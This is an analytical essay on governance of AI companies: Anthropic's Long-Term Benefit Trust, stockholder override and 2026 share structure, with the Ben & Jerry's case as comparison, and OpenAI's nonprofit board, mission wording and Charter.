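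The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Anthropic's filing for its public offering would still require directors to follow public-benefit provisions if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the Class T stock.

### Who can enforce the Trust agreement

Because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue, somebody else needs the power to hold the trustees to their duties. Delaware law lets the trust agreement name who has this power. Morley and colleagues wrote that Anthropic's agreement names the company itself, along with groups of stockholders who have held a large enough share of the company for long enough. They did not specify the share or the length of time. The waiting period would presumably keep out investors who bought stock just to sue.

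Stein-Perlman initially feared that this was a simple way for Anthropic or its stockholders to undermine the Trust. But the power to enforce an agreement is narrower than the power to amend it. Stockholders who went to court would normally have to show that the trustees had broken the agreement, and a disagreement about AI safety wouldn't be enough.

But the people who can enforce the agreement have much more reason to complain about some failures than others. Stockholders could sue if they thought the trustees had neglected profit. According to Morley and colleagues, members of the public who thought the trustees had neglected humanity could not sue, and would have to hope that Anthropic or its stockholders did.

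### Whether the threat would be enough

Stein-Perlman's main criticism of the override is that it could constrain the trustees even if no one uses it. He argued on AI Lab Watch that trustees who know stockholders can remove their powers may avoid doing anything stockholders would strongly dislike. An outsider would then see a Trust that was never overridden and might take this as a sign of its strength. He also thought Anthropic's secrecy about the percentages was a bad sign, since publishing them would do the company little harm unless they were embarrassing.

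When he later found the figures in the certificate, he wrote that his concerns still applied in some form, but that finding nothing terrible was mildly reassuring. He objected mainly to the secrecy. He never claimed that the Trust should have as much power as possible, and he accepted that other groups might need some power over it in case it collapsed or did something illegitimate.

Fried and Reiter described the same threat and approved of it. They called people in the trustees' position "self-appointed mission guardians" because these people choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. Most critics worry that such guardians will do too little, since founders, investors and employees with shares all want the company to make money. Fried and Reiter argued that guardians can also do too much. Because nobody can dismiss them or pay them according to how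 much good they do for humanity, they may hurt both investors and their own mission.

They called the override a "kill switch" and thought it would work mostly by making trustees cautious. Fried told Fortune that if investors really disliked what the trustees were planning, "I expect the guardians will back off" (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Stein-Perlman predicted nearly the same thing. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, similarly reassured investors in November 2023, after OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive and then had to take him back. According to TIME, he told them the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic.

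Whether the threat is good depends on when stockholders would carry it out. Fried and Reiter expected them to hold back if humanity were really in danger, because a supermajority probably wouldn't object to the trustees' actions, or would fear public anger and government intervention. They thought stockholders would be most likely to act when trustees were being unreasonable and few people would miss them.

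This may be too optimistic about the hardest cases. The Trust is most useful when the danger is serious but uncertain and a delay would be expensive, since a company hardly needs trustees to stop a new AI model that everyone can see is dangerous. In those cases, investors who stand to lose billions may sincerely believe that the trustees are being unreasonable, and the public may not know enough to be angry. Fried and Reiter conceded that the override makes trustees more likely to do too little, but they still recommended it, relying mainly on evidence from an ice cream company.

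### The Ben & Jerry's case

Ben & Jerry's was a Vermont company known for its progressive politics when the consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000. To win the deal, Unilever agreed to an unusual board of eleven directors. Unilever chose two, and the other nine were independent directors who chose their own successors and whom Unilever could not remove. The board was primarily responsible for the company's "social mission" and for protecting the brand, and it directed charitable giving. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

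For about twenty years the two sides kept their disputes private. According to the independent directors, the chief executive wanted to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008, and Unilever kept it open after the directors objected. If so, they protected the town from a closure that the company's owner had wanted.

The arrangement broke down over Israel. A businessman named Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's there under licence since the late 1980s, including in territory beyond Israel's 1967 borders. On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would end sales in what it called the Occupied Palestinian Territory and would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. It also said the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The Unilever-appointed chief executive had added that line to the announcement against the independent directors'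 wishes, and they publicly disowned it.

More than thirty US states had laws against dealing with companies that boycott Israel. At least six of them ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of the company's stock. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion in a short period around the announcement. Gioino gave larger figures, reporting that seven states sold almost $1 billion of holdings and that Unilever's value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Zinger sued, and so did some of Unilever's investors. In 2022 Unilever's chief executive announced that he would retire.

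Unilever settled with Zinger in June 2022 by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The independent directors sued Unilever about a week later. To settle, Unilever agreed to make two payments of $2.5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups, and later to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or almond farmers. The directors sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of breaking that agreement and blocking their public statements, which Unilever denied.

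Unilever separated its ice cream business into the Magnum Ice Cream Company in 2025. During the separation, Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit directors to nine years, including years already served. This removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, which left only the two directors the owner had chosen. The former directors have asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

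Fried and Reiter concluded that the guardians had caused "double trouble": they had cost Unilever's investors far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth, and a licensee they had tried to drop could now sell the ice cream indefinitely. Fried disclosed that he had served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

### Does Ben & Jerry's support a stockholder override?

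The case shows that guardians can be expensive for investors, which helps explain why investors would want a way to remove them. But how much the guardians cost investors in this case is uncertain. As Fried and Reiter acknowledged, Unilever published disappointing financial results at about the time of the announcement. The headline of the news report they cite for the fall in Unilever's shares blamed rising commodity prices. The headline of their source for the chief executive's departure linked it to a "debacle" involving the drug company GSK and to the arrival of an activist investor.

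The failure of the mission is weaker evidence for an override. The independent directors wanted to stop the sales, and Unilever used its control of the business to make them permanent. The directors provoked this and seem to have misjudged how much power they had, but their plan failed because the owner could get around them, so stronger guardians might have succeeded. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, read the case this way, arguing that the structure that best serves a social mission also exposes it to a parent company with different motives and nobody to restrain it.

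If Ben & Jerry's had had a supermajority override, Unilever could have used it alone, because it owned all of the stock. It could have dismissed the directors in July 2021 and avoided most of the uproar. But it could also have dismissed them in 2008, when they objected to closing the factory, or they might have kept quiet because they knew that it could. The directors would have lost their independence for the twenty years before the uproar.

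Anthropic's stockholders are more divided than that, and an 85% vote is hard to win when investors disagree. The override is therefore less dangerous to the Trust than it would have been to Ben & Jerry's board, but it is also less useful as a remedy for bad trustees, since stockholders with a little over 15% of the votes could protect them if the separate votes failed too.

Fried and Reiter identified only three companies in which such guardians can override investors, Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic, and they didn't claim that such guardians always do harm. Anthropic has had no public crisis so far, but as they admitted, this could be due to its youth or the particular people in charge, and nobody has tested the override.

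Fried and Reiter's strongest complaint is that the Ben & Jerry's directors went beyond their job. The merger agreement tied the board to the company's historical social mission, which the articles of incorporation described as "nonpartisan", and Fried and Reiter argued that a stand on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict was neither historical nor nonpartisan. If they were right, someone should have been able to stop the directors, but not necessarily the owner. When Unilever refused to fund two groups that Mittal had chosen, the two sides went to an arbitrator, who ruled in March 2024 that the refusal was reasonable. Anthropic could similarly have let stockholders remove trustees only after an independent arbitrator had found that the trustees were ignoring the Trust's purpose. That would have given investors some protection against reckless trustees, while leaving the trustees with less to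 fear from investors who simply wanted more money.

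## Who can change Anthropic's commitments under its 2026 share structure

Anthropic's stock market listing gave its founders a majority of the votes on most matters put to stockholders. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that the offering had closed. Investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion.

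The 2026 share structure makes it almost impossible for outside investors to change Anthropic's purpose against the founders' wishes. The founders can change it more easily than before, although the board must still propose the new wording. The founders also seem able to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust if enough employees agree.

### What each class of share can vote on

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company had to file with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of common stock.

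| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary stockholders | General matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, which holds one share | General matters, with 50.1% of all the votes | None |
| T | The Trust, which holds one share | Electing and removing the Class T directors, who make up most of the board | None |
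| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |

General matters are those that go to the stockholders as a whole, including the election of the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. The Class A shares together have 49.9% of these votes, however many shares there are. If Anthropic doubled their number, each one would count for half as much and Founder LLC would still have 50.1%.

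Amazon and Google are among the largest investors, but their Class N stock gives them no say in these votes. The Tech Portal put each company's stake at more than $100 billion at the offering price. If either sells its Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally become Class A and gain votes. But all Class A holders share the same 49.9% of the votes, so the added votes dilute other Class A holders without reducing the founders' majority.

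In Class E, the most unusual of the five classes, employees' votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the newsletter writer thezvi. This gives more say to employees who have less to gain personally from a high share price, though the charities they support would still benefit from one.

### How the founders use their majority

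Founder LLC has seven members: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela, the president; and five other co-founders. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority decides. As Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out, this means any four of the seven can cast all of the share's votes. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member.

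The founders' share of the votes is much larger than their share of the stock. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* listed each founder's holding at between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares, including some stock options, for a total of about 1.7 billion. The Tech Portal valued the company's outstanding shares at about $1.1 trillion at the offering price, which implies roughly 13.3 billion shares. On these figures, the seven founders own about 13% of the company, and four founders with about 7% can direct more than half of the general votes.

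Ordinary investors matter much more if the founders can't agree, because the Class A stockholders then in effect make the decision. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in a deadlock, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose one founder has left, the other six divide three against three over a proposal, and 60% of the Class A votes favour it. The proposal would then also receive 60% of the Class F votes, and it would pass with 60% overall.

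Fewer people are needed to control the Class F share as founders leave. The share ends only after Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If only three remained, two could direct 50.1% of the votes. Those two might own very little of the company by then, because each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stock. Lichtenberg wrote that a founder could give away 98% and keep the same say.

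A donor can give shares to charity and still vote them. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

### The disputed seventh director

Press reports disagree about how many of the seven directors the Trust can choose. The Tech Portal counted four. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported that one of the four also needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the AP expected the founders to control.

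Both reports can be right, because the Trust can hold the only vote for four seats and still need someone else's approval of its candidate for one of them. This fits what Anthropic told investors, that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors. Similarly, thezvi wrote that the Trust elects a majority of the board but called one of its seats "trickier".

On the best count, therefore, the Trust chooses three directors freely, the general vote fills three seats, and the seventh director needs the approval of both the Trust and the committee. Without that seventh director, the Trust's directors are not a majority. NDTV Profit explained that the Trust can't dismiss Anthropic's chief executive itself, so it would need a majority of the board to do that too.

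The committee can't install a director the Trust refuses to elect. But it could hold out for a candidate the founders like, or leave the seat empty. With the seat empty, the other six directors could split three to three. Before the offering, the chief executive could break most ties. If he still can, an empty seat would favour the founders.

Nasdaq usually requires a listed company's nominating committee to be independent. Anthropic is exempt because the Trust can elect most of the company's directors, which makes it a "controlled company" under the exchange's rules. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article on KSL.com, reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The Trust's power over the board therefore allows a founder to sit on the committee that can reject the Trust's candidate.

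Boards normally appoint their own committees, so four Trust directors voting together might be able to replace this committee's members, but three would need another director's vote. The Trust would do best to insist on an independent-minded seventh director from the start, since that person's vote could later decide who sits on the committee.

### What vote would change the purpose?

Only the board can propose a new purpose, so four Trust directors voting together could still block one. If the board did propose a change, Delaware's default rule would require a majority of the outstanding votes to approve it. Four founders could supply that majority through the Class F share without any outside investor's support. The same would be true of a proposal to stop being a public benefit corporation.

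Newly listed companies often require two thirds of the votes for important amendments. Founder LLC has 50.1% of the votes, so under that rule it would be about 16.6 percentage points short. The Class A shares have the other 49.9%, so holders of about 33.2% of the Class A votes would have to vote with the founders.

The founders' own Class A shares would provide some of those votes. If all seven founders agreed and held 13% of the Class A stock, they would need about another 20% from other Class A holders. They might need slightly less, because the company also has non-voting Class N shares, so the founders probably hold a larger percentage of the Class A stock than of the whole company. If they had given most of their shares to charities that voted independently, they would need closer to the full third.

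The majority rule seems more likely to apply to changes to the purpose. In Anthropic's earlier certificates, the special thresholds protected the Trust's rights and the amendment rules but apparently did not cover the article stating the public benefit. If Anthropic kept that pattern when it went public, four founders can approve a new purpose. If it adopted a two-thirds rule for the purpose, they need substantial support from other stockholders.

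Under either rule, outside investors can't change the purpose against the founders' wishes. Even if every Class A stockholder voted for a change, they would have only 49.9% of the votes. This is the strongest protection the new structure gives the mission, and it depends on at least four founders wanting to keep it.

### Can anyone still overrule the Trust?

It is harder to remove the Trust's right to elect directors than to change the wording of Anthropic's purpose. The Trust holds the only Class T share, so Delaware's separate class vote should let it veto an amendment that removed this right.

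But some changes don't appear to need the Trust's consent. Thezvi concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees presumably vote on this through their Class E shares.

If that reading is correct, stockholders can still override the Trust, but the founders would now need their employees' support to do it. Under the certificate's earlier thresholds, an override needed 85% of the combined vote or large majorities in three separate votes, so many outside investors would have had to agree.

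This should make the trustees less afraid of investors. If they delayed a profitable model because they thought it was dangerous, fund managers couldn't remove them without the founders' help. Employees also know more about the company's models than most investors do, and many presumably joined because they cared about the mission.

However, employees are less independent of the founders. An override might follow an argument between the trustees and the chief executive, who would then be asking his own employees to take his side. Employees also own stock, and the Class E rules reduce its influence only to the extent that the people with the most votes have given up their financial interest. The new override shifts power from people who might want more profit to people who trust Anthropic's management.

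The Trust agreement could settle, for example, whether the founders and employees can only replace the trustees or can also rewrite the Trust's purpose. According to loops, the agreement was still private on 7 October 2026. Anthropic has since filed 33 exhibits with the prospectus, according to Rijo, but it is unconfirmed whether the agreement is one of them.

### What happens when Class F or Class T ends

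The Class F share would end only if five of the seven founders left Founder LLC. The employees' Class E shares would end with it, according to thezvi, and the Class A stockholders would then decide general matters alone. Lichtenberg found that the Class T share has no expiry date, so the Trust would keep its directors.

The end of Class F would also change how directors are elected. Reuters reported that the board would divide into three groups of similar size, with members serving three-year terms. Only two or three of the seven directors would face election in a typical year. A hostile buyer of most Class A shares would need several elections to replace the directors outside the Trust's control, and would still have no vote on the Trust's own seats.

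At that point, a board with a majority of Trust directors would have to propose any change to the purpose, and the Class A stockholders would have to approve it. Ordinary investors would gain a veto they lack while the founders control 50.1% of the votes. thezvi thought the Trust would effectively run Anthropic from then on, but that this would probably happen well after the AI advances that Anthropic expects to transform the world.

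It would also become unclear who could correct the trustees. If only the founders and employees can overrule the Trust, they would presumably lose that power along with their special shares, unless Anthropic's documents pass it to someone else. Trustees who choose their own successors would then answer to no stockholders. Anthropic originally defended the override as a remedy for this problem, so it would be odd for the override to end just as the Trust became most powerful.

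Class T has no end date, but Anthropic has planned for the possibility that it will end. The company told investors it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", according to Reuters. If Class T ended while the founders still had their special share, the general vote would presumably fill every seat on the board. Four founders could then choose all seven directors, and those directors could propose a new purpose for the same four founders to approve. If Class F had already ended, the Class A stockholders would have that power instead.

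If Anthropic lost the Trust, its directors would still have to balance profit against the public benefit, because that duty comes from the company's status as a public benefit corporation. But the stockholders who elected the directors could also vote to end that status. Without a Trust to elect some of the directors, no one outside the ordinary stockholder vote could stop them.

Anthropic has good reason to want some flexibility, since the law might change so that the Trust's powers no longer make sense. But the company has planned for the possibility that the Trust will no longer exist, which matters to anyone who was reassured by it.

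### The case for founder control

Anthropic argues that its founders will protect the mission better than the stock market would. The company described them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Anthropic also warned investors that its decisions might conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term.

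Protection from takeovers is a large part of this argument, because a company that worries about the wrong people controlling powerful AI has an obvious reason to make itself hard to buy. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reported Anthropic's warning that the structure could hinder an unwanted merger, a public offer to buy stockholders' shares, or an attempt to vote out directors.

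Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, illustrated the danger to the Associated Press with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had not trusted Musk to police public debate, refusing him would have breached their duties to stockholders, because he had offered far more than their advisers thought the company was worth. Gadinis said a public benefit charter is meant to avoid this situation.

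The Delaware court's ruling in the MPower case freed the directors of public benefit corporations from the duty to maximise the sale price, which helps them refuse a buyer. At Anthropic, the founders' votes offer even stronger protection, because a buyer could acquire every Class A share on the market and still lose a general vote. These protections work only against a buyer whom the founders oppose. If the founders and the board both wanted to sell, the founders' extra votes would make the sale easier.

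### The doubts

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the "real test" will come when the public benefit becomes costly. She expected pressure from competitors, particularly Chinese developers whose models have fewer restrictions, and wondered whether Anthropic and OpenAI would then reconsider their safeguards.

Controlling the votes doesn't free the founders from financial pressure. The Tech Portal reported that Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $69.8 billion of that was due within 12 months, slightly more than a year of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. Rijo also reported that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Google's Class N shares have no general vote, but founders considering delaying a model would still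 have to consider how the delay might affect that funding.

Anthropic has money to get through a delay. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the offering raised tens of billions more. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Dario Amodei said on the day of the listing that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control, and that it would not bend to business or political pressure.

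The prospectus seems less bold than Amodei's public assurance. As thezvi reads it, Anthropic won't slow the advance of the most powerful AI on its own and thinks the whole industry has to take most of the necessary steps. A company could, without contradicting itself, hold back an unsafe model of its own while refusing to slow down in general. But Amodei's assurance sounds broader than that, and four founders could interpret it narrowly without asking any stockholder.

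Kreps also worries that Silicon Valley has "echo chambers" in which people really believe that their work is good for humanity. This is a more serious objection to founder control than that the founders might be greedy. The structure protects Anthropic from investors who would trade the mission for money, but much less from founders who have convinced themselves that a bad decision is right.

The founders may face strong temptations of this kind. According to thezvi, Anthropic's plan depends on "closing the loop", in which AI systems improve their successors, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this. Someone who believes that Anthropic must win and that its victory would be good for humanity could accept great risk in the name of the mission. The founders wouldn't need to change the company's purpose to do this, because they could sincerely say they were following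 it.

It is also hard for outsiders to show that they are wrong. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Profit is much easier to measure, so a failure to make money will probably become obvious long before a failure to benefit humanity.

### How far power has moved

Power in stockholder votes has moved almost entirely from investors to founders. Earlier in 2026, the founders owned about 13% of Anthropic and could barely block an override of the Trust, if at all. They now have 50.1% of the general votes through Founder LLC and about 6% more through their own Class A shares. Outside investors can affect the result only if the founders deadlock or a proposal needs more than a simple majority.

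Anthropic's Nasdaq listing has made it easier for investors to sue over the public benefit. In a private company worth $1.1 trillion, they would need to hold 2% of the stock, or $22 billion. They now need only $2 million of Anthropic's stock, or about 24,100 shares at the offering price.

Control of the board has changed less. The Trust still has more influence over it than any other body, though it must share the choice of the seventh director. Its trustees matter more now that investors can no longer check the founders. Lichtenberg listed Neil Buddy Shah, Richard Fontaine, Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October, with one seat empty. The Trust looked to thezvi like a body for good corporate governance, without much focus on AI safety. Trustees like these may be good at noticing a conflict of interest or a badly run company, but may find it harder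 to tell seven founders who know far more about AI that a model is too dangerous to release.

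## OpenAI's nonprofit board and its power over the mission and the Charter

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit with no stock, so it had no stockholders to vote on anything. Its directors chose their own successors and could change its stated purpose by their own vote. At Anthropic, by contrast, founders, investors, employees and trustees all have some kind of vote or veto.

### What the directors could change

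OpenAI attached its first certificate of incorporation and its bylaws to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) it sent to California's attorney general. The certificate gives the company's specific purpose as funding the "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". It adds that the technology will benefit the public, that OpenAI will try to make it open source "when applicable", and that the company does not exist for anyone's private gain, but it doesn't mention AGI or humanity.

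This doesn't quite match the company's later account. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its founders had "adopted the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity". The founders may well have had that mission in mind in 2015, but the one they stated in their filing was different.

The bylaws, which took effect in January 2016, made the directors the corporation's only "members", who hold the votes in a nonprofit much as stockholders do in a business. The certificate states that the corporation has no members, which looks like a drafting slip, but it made little difference because only the directors could vote either way. Only they could elect directors, remove them with or without cause, or amend the bylaws. They also voted on changes to the certificate, any sale of substantially all the assets, and closing the corporation.

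The bylaws required no supermajority for any of this. They allowed up to seven directors. A majority of the directors had to attend a meeting, and a majority of those present could act, so on a full board four directors could meet and three of them could rewrite the bylaws. Directors could also act as members without a meeting or notice if a majority of them signed a written consent. In August 2017 the registration form listed only three directors: Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Chris Clark, who was then OpenAI's president. Any two of them could have removed the third by signing such a consent.

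### What charity law forbade

The directors had much less freedom over OpenAI's property than over the wording of its mission. The certificate "irrevocably dedicated" the property to the company's charitable purposes. If OpenAI closed, anything left after it had paid its debts had to go to another charity or to a government for public use. The stockholders of a public benefit corporation can vote to drop its purpose and then keep whatever the business earns, but a charity's directors can't do that.

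Not for Private Gain (April 2025) is an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware from a group of law professors, AI researchers, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees. It relied on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware case in which the court held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose and protect the charity's assets. An action that clearly threatens either goes beyond the corporation's legal powers, and approval by directors with no personal interest in it doesn't make it valid.

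A charity must also use contributions for the purposes they were given for, even if another use would benefit the public. The letter's example was a nonprofit devoted to the safe development of nuclear technology that sold control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025) made a related argument under California law, which dedicates all of a charity's assets to charitable purposes.

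The effect of rewriting the purpose itself is less clear. OpenAI dedicated its property to the purposes in one article of its certificate, and its directors could vote to amend that article. Suppose a donor gave money in 2016 because she wanted open-source AI, and the directors later adopted a purpose that didn't mention it. The rule about contributions suggests that her gift stayed tied to the old purpose and that the new wording governed only later gifts. But the rule would be hard to apply if OpenAI had already spent her money on salaries and computers.

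The donor would probably have needed an attorney general to take up her case. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, and California, where it held its assets, could enforce the directors' duty on the public's behalf. The public doesn't have this protection against the directors of a PBC.

### How OpenAI bound its for-profit arm

By 2019 OpenAI wanted far more money than donors would give. OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, and wrote that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. According to The Week's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* (2026), Microsoft initially invested $1 billion and had invested more than $13 billion by 2024. OpenAI capped Microsoft's return at 100 times its initial investment, and Microsoft got no seat on the nonprofit's board.

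The nonprofit controlled the new for-profit business through its wholly owned company, OpenAI GP LLC, which had the power to manage it. The nonprofit's directors could therefore make the business's decisions themselves, whereas a stockholder who controls an ordinary corporation can choose its directors but can't normally make their decisions for them. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could have a financial stake in the business, and those who did couldn't vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

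The operating agreement, which governed OpenAI's for-profit arm, also put the mission first. In a follow-up letter in May 2025, Not for Private Gain (2025) quoted its statement that the company's duty to the mission and the principles of OpenAI's Charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". OpenAI gave the same warning to people who invested in it through a company called Aestas. The front page of the *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) told them that the company might never make a profit and could spend all its cash on research without owing them anything.

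The attorneys general could enforce the mission against the business as well as the charity, because they could supervise the nonprofit's directors, who also ran the for-profit arm. An attorney general who thought the company was putting profit ahead of its mission could have acted against those directors.

But OpenAI never published the whole operating agreement, so outsiders couldn't tell who had to approve a change to it. The quoted passage also committed the business to a mission and a Charter that OpenAI could rewrite. Investors had to accept that the mission came first, but nothing in the passage prevented the nonprofit's directors from changing that mission.

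The arrangement ended in October 2025, when the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation. Its directors now balance the mission against stockholders' interests, but according to Not for Private Gain's *November update*, they must consider only the mission on safety and security issues.

### How the wording of the mission changed

OpenAI has described its mission in its certificates and in its annual nonprofit tax returns. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the returns for 2016 to 2024. The table combines its findings with the mission statements in the two certificates.

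| Date or tax year | Document | Wording | Who had to approve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Certificate | Fund AI research, development and distribution; benefit the public; open source "when applicable" | The lawyer who filed it |
| 2016 | Tax return | Advance "digital intelligence" to benefit "humanity as a whole", "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; help the world build safe AI; share plans openly | An officer |
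| 2018 | Tax return | Drops the promise to share plans openly | An officer |
| April 2020 | Certificate | "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | The directors |
| 2020 | Tax return | Drops "as a whole" | An officer |
| 2021 | Tax return | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity; develop and deploy safe AI | An officer |
| 2022 and 2023 | Tax returns | Build AI that "safely benefits humanity" | An officer |
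| 2024 | Tax return | Ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" | An officer |

The tax authorities can use the mission statement in a nonprofit's tax return to judge whether the nonprofit is keeping to its mission and deserves its tax exemption. But nothing in OpenAI's 2016 bylaws required the directors to vote on that statement. On 17 November 2025, Altman signed OpenAI's *Form 990 (2024)* (2025), which omits the word "safely" from the mission statement.

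Journalists paid more attention to the deletion of "safely" than to any other change. Fortune (2026) reported that the word had appeared in every earlier return, but Willison found it only in those for 2022 and 2023. Every earlier return had mentioned safe AI in some form, however, so Fortune was right that OpenAI had removed all reference to safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, noticed the deletion while reading the return. In *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, he linked it to OpenAI's transformation into a business increasingly focused on profits.

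OpenAI may have changed the sentence for a more innocent reason, to bring its tax return into line with its certificate, which mattered more. The new sentence closely matches the purpose that OpenAI had put in the certificate by April 2020. Jesse Fried told Gioino that the deletion was "not that consequential", because the attorneys general still required OpenAI's nonprofit to focus on safety.

The same edit removed "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which seems a more important loss. OpenAI had used this phrase in every tax return since 2016, including its *Form 990 (2023)*. A general aim of benefiting humanity leaves open what the company will do when a harmful decision would make a lot of money, and this phrase came close to settling that. It became harder to take literally after OpenAI took on investors in 2019, though the profit cap and the operating agreement still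 gave it some substance.

OpenAI had also told people who donated in 2016 that it wanted to share its plans openly, and it dropped this statement from its tax return for 2018. It may have had good safety reasons for sharing less, but an officer couldn't release it from any promise to its donors by signing a tax return.

### What OpenAI promised in the Charter

In 2018 OpenAI published a statement of principles called the OpenAI Charter, in which it wrote, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a duty to act in someone else's interests, as a trustee must for the person whose money she looks after. In the Charter's terms, therefore, OpenAI owes humanity a duty and doesn't just do work that benefits it.

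This makes it harder to read the Charter as just a sincere account of a plan. So does a 2018 remark by Altman, quoted in the April 2025 open letter. About things OpenAI would refuse to do for money, he said, "we made this public so the public would hold us accountable to that". He seemed to offer the public some of the authority that, in Owens's view, makes something a promise.

The Charter's most specific promise is that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI was worried that companies close to building AGI might compete so hard that they had no time for safety precautions. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

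If a careful rival announced that it would probably build AGI by the end of next year, the Charter would require OpenAI to stop competing with it and perhaps to lend it researchers and computers. That would be extremely expensive for OpenAI's investors, so it made sense for the operating agreement to put the Charter ahead of profit. Outsiders could also check whether OpenAI had complied, which they can't easily do with a promise to benefit humanity.

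However, OpenAI decides whether the rival is careful enough and close enough to AGI. The promise also applies only if the rival gets close "before we do". In September 2026, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era". According to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said he personally thought "we're there". The Charter still defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and OpenAI's launch materials didn't show that Astra met this definition.

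If OpenAI has already built AGI, no rival can build it first, and the promise can never apply. OpenAI doesn't appear to have drawn this conclusion, but its leaders could do so without changing the Charter or asking the directors to vote.

OpenAI introduced the Charter as the strategy it had refined over the previous two years, so a defender could argue with some justification that readers should have expected the company to revise it. But the Charter also shows that OpenAI knew how to leave itself room to change, because OpenAI warned in it that safety and security concerns would probably lead it to publish less of its research. It gave no such warning about helping a safer rival, apart from leaving the details to later agreements.

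### Who could change the Charter

The Charter contains no procedure for amending it. OpenAI posted it on its website, and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as enacted by a private company. The nonprofit's directors could presumably have rewritten it at any time, and the company's managers might have been able to do so without a vote.

While the operating agreement was in force, the for-profit arm had a contractual duty to follow the Charter's principles. The open letter warned in April 2025 that OpenAI had not said whether a public benefit corporation would keep the Charter's promise to stop and assist, and that such a corporation could easily abandon it. The purpose CNA quoted from OpenAI Group's certificate includes the mission but not the Charter.

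In April 2026 OpenAI published a new set of five principles. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described this as Altman rewriting the company's principles. Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* compared the new set with the 2018 version and found that it no longer includes the commitment to step aside for a safer project.

The last of the new principles is "adaptability". In *Our principles*, OpenAI said it was prepared to update its positions as it learned more and would be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* interpreted this as OpenAI explicitly reserving the right to change course.

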